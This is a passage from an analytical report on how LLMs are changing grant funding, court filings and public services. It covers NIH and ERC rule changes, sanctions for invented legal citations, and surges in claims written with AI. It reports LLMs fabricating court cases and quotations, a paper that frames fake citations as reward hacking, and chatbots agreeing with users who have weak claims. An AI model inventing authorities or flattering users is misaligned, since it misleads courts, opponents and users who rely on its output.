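The study also can't show that AI caused either pattern. Investigators chose when to use an LLM, and they may have used it more for routine follow-up projects than for risky new ideas. Follow-up projects would resemble earlier work and might do better at NIH whether or not an LLM helped write the abstract. An abstract can also become more similar to others because its wording is more standard, even if the science stays the same. The method also misses people who ask an LLM for ideas and then write the text themselves.

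In Northwestern's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says the team can only speculate about why NIH differs. NIH reviewers may favour steady projects that yield several papers, and an LLM may help applicants fit that template. Because NIH has only so much money to award, any benefit would shrink as more applicants used the same tools, though their proposals would still be more alike.

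### Rules on AI and on numbers

NIH responded with two rules for applications due from 25 September 2025. It will not consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are, and it accepts at most six applications per investigator each calendar year. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), some investigators had been submitting unusually large numbers of applications, possibly with AI. Applicants may still use AI in limited ways to reduce paperwork.

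NIH's rule on AI depends largely on applicants' honesty. The University of California, San Francisco, requires its investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a research misconduct investigation, according to the University of Rochester. Rees and Wilsdon call bans unenforceable, and Rees says that detectors produce a huge number of false positives. A false positive could end a researcher's career. Many of the AI-assisted abstracts that Qian and colleagues found may be permitted, since an LLM seems to have modified only a small share of their sentences.

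The limit of six applications is much easier to enforce, but it affects few people. In 2024 only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six. The limit would stop one person from submitting forty, but not thousands of people from submitting two instead of one.

In a survey by Poland's National Science Centre (NCN, 2026), 60% of researchers who had applied for its grants thought the centre should allow generative AI in preparing proposals, but two thirds opposed using it to evaluate them.

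The ERC tried to reduce applications by making unsuccessful applicants wait longer. Under the existing rules, an applicant who gets a C at the first step of assessment misses the next two annual calls, and an applicant who gets a B misses the next call. In April 2026 the ERC announced that it would add a year to these waits. Its president, Maria Leptin (2026), also warned first-time applicants that similar restrictions might follow in 2028 and 2029, and advised them to consider whether this was the best time to apply.

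Leptin's reason was the panels' workload. Grove (2026) reports in *If the ERC is the victim of its own success* that some panels now have more than 250 proposals for a week-long meeting, up from between 50 and 150, and that a panel can grow only so much before it stops working as a group. In a 40-hour week, a panel has less than ten minutes for each of 250 proposals, compared with 24 minutes each for 100.

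More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter arguing that the change would penalise good proposals, discourage early-career researchers and hurt those at poorer institutions most. It would also have applied to people who submitted proposals before they knew about the longer wait. Within two weeks the ERC withdrew most of the change. It dropped the longer waits for individual grants but kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups (ERC, 2026). A researcher with a recent B or C on an individual proposal cannot join a Synergy bid in 2027.

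A waiting period makes sense if a low score means a weak proposal. When proposals are hard to tell apart, some applicants get a B through bad luck, and a longer ban hurts them more. Munger adds that if people see selection as a lottery, they will want to apply as often as possible. An applicant with a 5% chance each time has about a 14% chance of winning at least once in three tries. The ERC therefore has a reason to limit repeat bids, though applicants' resentment of the limit is equally justified.

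By October, the ERC had dropped its requirement that panels discuss every project in depth. Leptin said this would save time and leave detailed analysis to reviewers' discretion. Journals responded similarly with desk rejections, but ERC panels now have to choose among proposals that are harder to tell apart. Leptin also warned that researchers who rely on the same algorithms could produce a mass of similar, empty content.

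Oded Rechavi, a biologist at Tel Aviv University who co-founded an AI platform for improving papers and proposals, expects that researchers who can review their own drafts will submit fewer and better proposals. So far, submission counts have mostly gone up, and if every proposal got better, scores would bunch even closer together.

### Judging people instead of proposals

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to pay less attention to the written proposal and more to the investigator, the team, and their past and current research. They suggest using AI to build a profile of each applicant from publications, collaborations, range of methods and career path. Funders could then shortlist people whose record matches what they promise. Rees argues in *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (Times Higher Education, 2026) that funders should evaluate what AI agents can't simulate.

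This follows Spence's logic, because a record of finished research takes years to build, while a proposal can now be written quickly. But parts of the record are becoming easier to produce too. Researchers who use LLMs tend to post more preprints, so counting papers would reward some of the same AI use that funders are trying to discount. A dataset that others rely on, or a result that others have reproduced, would be harder to imitate.

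Henrik Toft Simonsen, a plant biologist at Jean Monnet University in France, wants the ERC to shorten first-round proposals to three or four pages and remove the CV, so that reviewers judge the idea rather than the person. This would be fairer to newcomers, but an LLM can write three good pages as easily as ten, and reviewers would have even less information to tell proposals apart.

The main objection to track records is that they partly measure earlier luck. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) cites a 2018 study of Dutch early-career grants by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt. It compared applicants just above and just below the funding line, whose review scores were almost identical. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied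 less often. The researchers did not find that the winners' advantage came from better work made possible by the first grant, and having won a grant seemed to help by itself.

Bunched scores would make this worse. In the worked example, the share of grants that went to merely good proposals rose from about four in ten to about two in three. If funders choose later grants by track record, that early luck will shape whole careers. A record could still help a panel judge whether someone can do the work, but the panel would have to discount past grants, which is difficult when those grants also paid for the papers on the record.

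Funders also have the least track record to go on in the schemes where they most need another way to choose. Applications have risen most steeply for Marie Curie fellowships and ERC Starting Grants, which both serve people early in their careers. Someone one year past a doctorate has a few papers, often written in a supervisor's laboratory, so ranking these applicants by their record would partly rank their supervisors.

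Giving past success more weight would also make the gap between countries harder to close. Greece, Portugal and the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004 have about a quarter of the EU's population, but their researchers won only about a twentieth of ERC grants between 2007 and 2023.

Rees and Wilsdon recognise these risks and recommend judging people by what is reasonable at their career stage, with protections such as ring-fenced funding. Trattner and LaRosa reply that lower expectations do not give anyone the resources to build a record. They describe one researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers, and another who wants to study a widely used English-language system. The second researcher already has data, measures and early results, so a panel can reasonably call that project more feasible. If panels keep deciding this way, the small language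 stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before.

Their remedy is a small preparation grant, which funders would award based on how much uncertainty the work would resolve. The researcher could use it to collect a first dataset or find a partner, then compete for a full grant. Trattner has also argued for giving documented delivery more weight than skill at writing applications, so the disagreement with Rees and Wilsdon is mostly about who gets the chance to deliver. Preparation grants would also need proposals and reviewers, and applicants could write those proposals with the same LLMs. But because these grants are smaller, a funder could back more people and judge them later on what they had done.

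## Who answers for what a court filing says

Courts don't have time to verify every filing, so they make one person answerable for each. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. A lawyer who signs without checking can lose money, clients and eventually their licence. Judges can therefore assume that the cases cited in a brief exist and spend their time deciding whether they apply.

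Courts rarely had to enforce this over citations to cases that did not exist. Lawyers normally found the precedents they cited in a library or database, so a citation was evidence that somebody had looked up the case. LLMs can invent court decisions, as they invent journal references, with a plausible case name, volume and page number.

### One invented precedent

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first case of this kind to become famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late, and Mata's lawyers needed precedents to oppose the dismissal.

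The lawyer who drafted the reply asked ChatGPT for cases, and several of those it supplied did not exist. His firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal decisions, so checking the cases would have been inconvenient, but it would probably have taken less than an hour.

He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed. The colleague read the draft for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Checking them at this point would still have been quick, and the firm would have paid for the time.

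Avianca's lawyers then searched for the cases and told the court in March 2023 that they could not find several of them. Checking an invented case takes longer than confirming a real one, because the lawyer has to try the name, the docket number and other databases before telling a judge that it doesn't exist. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so Avianca paid for this search.

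The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find the cases either and ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. At Castel's request, the clerk of a federal appeals court searched that court's records and found that the docket number on one of the supposed opinions belonged to a different case. Castel then held a hearing and wrote a long decision, all at public expense.

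In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, payable to the court, and made them write to the real judges whom the fake opinions named as authors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Avianca had not asked for its costs and got nothing.

When a signer skips the check, the work passes to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) in *Who Checks the Citations?*. Some lawyers whom courts caught had blamed a lack of time. Legal citations also take longer to check than academic ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports running thousands of LLM-written citations through automatic look-ups, which could neither confirm nor rule out 9.4% of the legal ones. That is almost a hundred times the rate for academic citations,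 which free registries cover well. Many court decisions are easy to find only in subscription databases, which large firms already have but people without lawyers usually don't.

### Sanctions and rules since 2023

Castel made clear that he would have treated the lawyers more leniently if they had admitted the error as soon as Avianca raised it. The programmer Simon Willison expected at the time that the publicity would deter other lawyers, but two years later he called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

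The leading English judgment came in June 2025, when the High Court dealt with two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In the first, a housing case, a barrister's grounds cited five precedents that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the law centre on the other side dismissed the problem as cosmetic. A judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the costs of the council, which had done the checking.

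In the second case, a solicitor put 45 authorities before the court, and 18 of them did not exist. His client had researched them with AI, and the solicitor had not checked them. The judges thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. They referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that the worst cases of this kind could amount to contempt of court or a crime. They also put some of the duty on heads of chambers and managing partners, who can train people and set rules before anyone signs a filing.

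US courts have raised their penalties. Liu and colleagues quote an Indiana court's 2025 explanation that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that appellate courts now impose fees and fines and refer lawyers to the bar. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 after three filings with fictitious citations, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Paying the opponent makes more sense than paying a fine to the court, since the opponent usually checked the citations.

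Other courts have changed what filers certify when they sign. In 2026 one state amended its rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited," according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, and Texas has proposed something similar. Formally, this adds little to Rule 11, but it may help people who don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. Courts say many people without lawyers don't know this.

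The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* reports that some US judges instead require filers to disclose that they used AI, and a few courts ban it. A judge can learn from a disclosure which tool somebody used, but not whether anybody checked the result. Disclosure will also become less informative as more people use AI. Hicks cites a survey from summer 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work.

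In early 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on a rule requiring disclosure of AI use. It mostly decided against one in its final report, published in October. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the council concluded that lawyers need not declare AI use in a statement of case or a written argument, as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. A new practice direction would set out the duty to verify and the penalties.

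The council treated evidence differently. A witness of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. Expert witnesses would have to disclose their use of AI in enough detail for the other side to test it. Treating evidence differently is sound because both sides can look up a precedent that an LLM suggested, but not what a witness remembers, so a witness's statement is useful only if the words came from the witness.

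The final report does not cover people without lawyers, who are the most likely to file invented cases. They were outside the working group's remit, but it recommended that the council urgently consider guidance for them. They have no regulator and no licence to lose. A judge can order them to pay costs, but many can't afford to, and some honestly believed what the chatbot told them.

Professional responsibility does not always work for lawyers either. In November 2026, *The Guardian* reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory, according to the report as quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

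### When the judge signs the error

Judges also sign text that other people have drafted, and they have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder suit contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in schools named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

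Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. They also tightened their procedures.

A Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce case in an order that relied on two court decisions that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as is common practice, and the judge missed the false citations. The judge's own office had not used AI. The wife had to appeal, and in June 2025 the appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

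In all three cases the careful reader was a party whom the error had harmed. Courts have this advantage over journals and over clients who commission reports, since neither has an opponent to look up false references. But it protects litigants only if they can recognise a false citation and afford to challenge it. When neither side has a lawyer, or one side doesn't turn up, the judge may be the only person who could check.

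### More cases without lawyers

Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) provides the best evidence on volume. It covers more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. From 2005 to 2022, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of cases, around 23,000 a year. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, when the share reached 16.8%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 by May.

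Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused this, because everyone got access to it at once. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and that filings by people without lawyers grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. He says in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has shown that AI produced lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached court.

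Hard times are unlikely to be the main cause, though. The number in 2025 was 79% above the old average, a much larger rise than in the recession. Hardship should also mean more defendants who can't afford a lawyer, but the number of defendants without one fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of plaintiffs without one nearly doubled. The growth came in civil rights, consumer credit and other cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, with almost none in patent or product liability cases. In all but six states, more people filed without a lawyer in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

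Shah and Levy also ran Pangram, the detector that *Organization Science* used, on 200 random complaints from each year since 2019, including complaints by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026.

Each case also produces more docket entries, which are the filings, orders and hearings that a court records. Shah and Levy counted the entries in the first 180 days of a case. The average for cases without lawyers rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in mid-2025. For cases with lawyers on both sides it rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers are writing more too. With more cases and more entries in each, total entries per court from cases without lawyers rose by 158%.

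Courts have kept up so far, at least in how quickly they finish cases. The share of these cases that ended within 180 days has stayed at its pre-pandemic level, and the number finished within that time each quarter has roughly doubled, from about 2,000 to over 4,000. Only Congress can create more judgeships, so judges and clerks may be working longer, taking time from other cases or reading each filing faster. The data don't show which, and only faster reading would mean that step 4 of the argument for decline is already happening in these courts.

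Queues have grown in other courts. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blame AI-written claims. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports this increase and lists 84 such surges in public services. In the UK, claims to employment tribunals rose 39% in the year to March 2026, and some hearings are now scheduled for 2029, according to *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026). A worker with a good claim may therefore wait three years while tribunals hear bad claims filed earlier.

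Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by people representing themselves in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, but its figures don't link the increase to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

### Do people without lawyers now do better?

Many people who file alone have no realistic alternative. Nan Zhong, a software manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none took the case. He speaks English as a second language and has no legal training. Law360 Pulse reports that he has used AI to draft his own briefs and partly defeat a motion to dismiss. In England, an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him over a defunct meter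 (Rose, 2026, *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*). A High Court judge has also let winning litigants in person (LiPs) recover the £1,488 they spent on an AI research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*).

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, says she often understands a person's argument better when AI helped write it, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. US courts have to read filings by people without lawyers generously, which takes time when the facts are hard to find. A clear AI-written complaint could save judges some of that time.

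The strongest evidence for this side is that the new cases do not look much worse than the old ones. If the effort of writing a complaint had mainly kept out weak claims, judges should now be dismissing a much larger share. In Shah and Levy's data, the share of quickly resolved cases that judges dismissed rose only from about 60% to 63%, while settlements rose from 20% to 23% and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Because there are many more cases, settlements within 180 days went from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Many of the plaintiffs who settled probably got something they would not have got before.

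These figures leave out cases that take longer than 180 days, which may be the stronger ones. A settlement also doesn't show that a claim was good, because a defendant may pay to avoid legal fees, and AI makes that pressure easier to apply. There were about five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements.

There is no evidence that people without lawyers now win more often. They still won under 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days. *The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, compares complaints that resemble AI writing with others that people without lawyers filed in the same period. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-like complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Among the AI-like complaints, 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the rest. In cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs with AI-like complaints won 6.4% of the time and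 the others won 8.4%, but 6.4% is only about 3 wins in 47 cases, so the difference means little.

The AI-like complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4, but still did worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the work of drafting used to discourage people with weak cases. He also suggests that a lawyer might have warned them off, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. The people who rely most on AI may also have had weaker cases, much as researchers who submitted AI-heavy papers to *Organization Science* did worse whichever of their papers the editors read. The study can't separate these explanations.

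The two studies are easy to reconcile. AI-like complaints were about a sixth of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher for them would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points, which would hardly show in Shah and Levy's totals.

Cohen-Sasson also doubts that the newcomers are mainly poor, because the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who got their filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But people filing for the first time in the sample brought 79.4% of the AI-like complaints, compared with 70.2% of the others, so a few people who file repeatedly do not explain the AI-like complaints. Having a court consider a claim can matter to someone even if they lose.

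AI can also ruin a good claim. James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck most of them and then threw out her case, though he believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer. In October 2026, Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned that courts can't give irrelevant AI filings an unlimited audience and described them as a problem for access to justice (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). Other litigants wait longer when a judge has to read hundreds of pages from one of them.

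### More errors or more checking?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has counted AI errors in court cases since April 2025. His database held 129 cases that May (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and a minority involve lawyers, according to Hicks.

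*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, counts court decisions rather than invented citations. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on false material from AI, plus a few where the court suspected AI but did not confirm it. A false citation affects the count only if someone catches it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose parties file 10,000 briefs a year, 2% contain an invented case, and opponents or judges catch a quarter of these. If each one caught leads to a decision in the database, the count is 50. The count would double if the number of briefs rose to 20,000, or if the number of briefs stayed the same and people caught half of the errors.

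Errors in filings have probably become more common, and people have probably become better at catching them. People without lawyers are filing more, and far more of their filings contain AI text. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for since *Mata*. Liu and colleagues ran an AI checking system on briefs that lawyers had filed in state supreme courts before LLMs existed, and found several citation errors. Some errors that courts now catch are of a kind that used to go unnoticed.

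The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first part of the fourth. This decline does not show that the problem is passing. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall, and he thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. It is small compared with the roughly 247,000 civil cases that US federal courts received in 2025, but nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed.

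Better models are a plausible explanation, but the evidence from before 2026 is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with early versions to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there was more to check. The experiment did not test the models that people used for most of 2026.

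Part of the fall reflects a delay in adding cases to the database. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. By 23 November the database had grown by 150, but only 117 of its cases dated from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The third-quarter figure will probably keep rising as Charlotin finds more. Judges may also write less about invented cases now that such cases are no longer remarkable.

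Errors in court filings may be getting harder to detect. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a filing that cited real decisions but attributed fake quotations to them. When the court pointed this out, the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, removed the quotation marks but left the wrong account of the cases in place. He had to pay $2,500. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the argument requires reading it. Machines also have more trouble with subtler errors. When Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in 1,300 excerpts, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% overall but only 53% of wrong page references, and its scores imply that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

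Checking a random sample of filings from each year with equal care, whether or not anyone had questioned them, would distinguish a rise in errors from a rise in checking. Shah and Levy already have 1,600 randomly chosen complaints going back to 2019, and they plan to look for invented citations in the text of cases. Complaints cite fewer precedents than briefs do, so the sample would need to include briefs.

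## Effort as a barrier to public services

People who complain to a public agency or apply for a benefit usually have no professional licence to lose, so agencies cannot rely on their signatures as courts rely on lawyers'. Many agencies have instead relied on hassle to limit demand. Freedman argues that modern states run on processes that are hard to use, often deliberately, and that officials design legal and regulatory routes assuming that few of the people who could use them will. If so, the first half of premise 1, that effort limited how much arrived, is true almost by design. For forty years before ChatGPT, researchers argued about whether that effort kept out the right people.

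### Three kinds of burden

This hassle is usually called administrative burden. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divide it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists and whether one qualifies for it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and appointments. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control people feel when officials examine their lives.

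The effort of learning about and claiming public services can keep many people from help they are entitled to. In the United States, almost everyone eligible for Social Security and Medicare, which cover nearly all older people, receives them. Programmes for people on low incomes have to check whether each applicant qualifies, and Moynihan and colleagues cite estimates that about two thirds of eligible people receive food stamps and 50% to 70% receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer Americans. Among people eligible for a tax credit for low earners, 43% had never heard of it and 33% wrongly thought they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority increased take-up by 41% among people who had not claimed at first.

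An LLM can explain the rules in plain language and write the letter, which handles much of the work of learning about a program and some of the work of meeting its requirements. It does less to reduce stigma. In one survey, 27% of people who were probably eligible for food stamps but did not receive them said they would not apply, many because they did not want to depend on the government or let others see that they needed help.

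Moynihan and colleagues think burdens can be justified, since a form may be meant to prevent fraud or ensure that money goes where the legislature intended. But they also describe burdens as a hidden form of politics. In Wisconsin, the difficulty of getting Medicaid changed under three successive governors in line with each one's political philosophy. A politician who wants fewer people to use a programme can add a form and present it as a technical fix, which causes much less public argument than cutting benefits would.

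### Who gives up first?

The classic defence of burdens is *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, by the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982). They call a burden an "ordeal" if it benefits nobody directly and serves only to sort applicants. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another, and the government can't tell them apart. If applying reduces an applicant's wellbeing by 11 units, only the first person applies. That person is 11 units worse off than with no ordeal, but the government saves the second payment and can spend it on someone who needs it more.

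The example works because the ordeal burdens both people equally. If the first person is ill, and the form is a burden of 110 units for them and 5 for the second person, only the second applies. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that such restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. This is Spence's condition for a costly signal, applied to need instead of ability.

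Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied this barrier in American disability benefits. When the Social Security Administration closed field offices, where staff help people apply, applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%. If 100 people used to apply and 50 qualified, then after a closure 90 would apply and 42 would qualify. If nothing else changed, eight of the ten who gave up would have qualified, compared with half of all applicants before. Some of the drop in recipients could also come from people who still applied but did worse without help. Either way, the extra burden kept money from people who met the standard, and the effect was largest for people with little education and moderately severe conditions. Much of the effect seems to have come from crowding at neighbouring offices, more than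 from longer journeys.

Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that, in theory, burdens can either help or hinder directing benefits to the poor. Burdens that take time help by deterring people whose time is well paid, but burdens that take reading and writing skill deter people who lack those skills, who tend to be poorer. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a study of a cash programme in Indonesia, points out that even the effect of burdens that take time is uncertain, because an hour in a queue may cost a rich person more money but harm a poor person more. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, conclude that burdens are a key source of inequality as well as a consequence of it.

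LLMs reduce the skill burden most, and that is the burden least likely to sort people by need. This is the best argument for welcoming them in public services. But they also reduce it for people without a good claim, so the result depends on how well the agency checks applications afterwards. In the Indonesian programme, officials apply an asset test, and better-off households that expect to fail it have little reason to make even a short trip to apply. When applying takes no effort, even a small chance of being wrongly approved is enough reason to try.

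### Eighty-four surges in demand

Making a service easier to reach usually brings in more requests, with or without AI. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems to the city, reports rose by 33%. Schmitz and colleagues, who cite that figure, looked for similar surges caused by AI. They use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where people's use of AI increases the number or complexity of requests to a government service enough to put it under substantial strain.

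They searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, benefits and public consultation. For each pair, an LLM with web search listed services that might be affected, which gave 2,288 candidates, or about 190 per country. Further LLM calls then looked for evidence on each one and criticised the result, for up to five rounds. The first author reviewed each recommendation and accepted 98% of them. The LLMs recommended removing the candidate in 95% of cases. To stay in, a service had to meet three conditions:

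- a specific way in which AI could make requests easier, such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online
- evidence that requests had changed in the way this would predict
- a public statement by a government body or a reputable outside source that AI was involved.

Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions. The LLM looked for likely cases instead of drawing a random sample, so this doesn't mean that about 4% of government services have the problem. The third condition removed the most candidates, so Schmitz and colleagues think they have probably missed many real cases. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

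Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%), with both happening in 42. In 87% of cases, the cause was people using an LLM to write legally sophisticated text with little effort, then submitting it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found little sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own.

These proportions depend partly on what officials can detect. A caseworker may recognise a chatbot's prose in a ten-page letter, but not in a form with a few short boxes. If AI helped another thousand people fill in such a form, the agency would see only that it had received more forms, which could have many causes. The share of cases involving more requests is therefore probably an underestimate.

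Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and in some of those the figures began rising before ChatGPT. They argue that doubters of AI's role would have to explain why so many officials in different countries independently made the same mistake. But the officials were not fully independent, since they read the same news, and an agency with a backlog would rather blame chatbots than its own management. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says that LLMs have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies, but the evidence varies a lot between individual cases in the dataset.

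The strain on public services has been moderate so far. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but less disruption than mass comment campaigns caused before LLMs. The more serious cases were in services where a successful request is worth money or forces the agency to act, and where only the difficulty of applying had kept the number of requests down.

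### Information requests in Australia

In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill to change its freedom of information law, under which anyone can ask for government documents. The bill would have introduced an application fee, banned anonymous requests and made some requests easier to refuse. It also included a 40-hour cap on processing a request, which was one of the main points of dispute in *Key issues*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report published by the Parliament of Australia.

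Ministers blamed AI for many of the anonymous requests. "Many of them, we're sure, are AI or bot-generated requests," said the health minister, Mark Butler, as quoted in Region (2025). He added that they might be linked to foreign powers, but also said the government did not know where they came from, so it is unclear how he could be sure. According to LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*, the government never published evidence for the claim. It could have tested this by running a random sample of old and new requests through an AI detector, as Shah and Levy did with court complaints.

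The lower house passed the bill in November 2025, and the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026, according to Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025). InDaily Qld's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reports that the conservative opposition, the Greens, independents and transparency groups had opposed it. Schmitz and colleagues name Australia's fee as a response that appears to work, but the bill never became law, so officials gained no new right to leave anonymous requests unread.

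Demand does seem to be growing. OAIC (2026), the regulator for privacy and information access, reported a rise for 2025–26 and described it as Australians engaging their rights. Its description and the ministers' may both be partly true, since a person who uses a chatbot to write a request is still exercising a right. The dispute has since moved to legal costs. In October 2026, members of parliament outside the main parties were trying to stop the government from using such costs to deter requests, according to The Point's *‘Financial coercion’*.

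### Property valuations in the Netherlands

Dutch municipalities set an official value for every home each year, and this value affects local taxes and income tax. Objecting is free for six weeks after the valuation, according to Menterwolde.info's *Midden-Groningen 'scoort' hoog met bezwaar maken tegen WOZ-waarde*. Schmitz and colleagues list these objections among the more serious cases in their dataset.

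Much of the pressure, however, came from firms that offered to object on an owner's behalf under "no cure, no pay" terms. When an objection succeeded, the municipality had to pay towards the costs. ESBL (2025), a research group on local taxes, describes years of rising objections, with a growing share from these firms. A law that took effect in 2024 cut the payments, and parliament cut them again for 2025. The figures below come from the Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), the yearly report of the national valuation regulator. The second row is calculated by subtraction.

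| Homes under objection | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through no-cure-no-pay firms | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
| By owners or others | 380,000 | 167,000 | 132,000 | 184,000 |
| Total | 685,000 | 355,000 | 286,000 | 220,000 |
| Share of objections upheld | 33.7% | 33.8% | 30.2% | not yet known |
| Average rise in home values | 17.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |

The total fell by two thirds in three years, while chatbots became much better and more widely used. If AI had been the main cause, cutting payments to firms would not have reduced the total so much. AI may have contributed to the 39% rise in objections from owners and others in 2026, but home values also rose almost twice as fast that year as the year before, which gives people more reason to object. The regulator's 2026 figure also includes complaints that municipalities settled informally.

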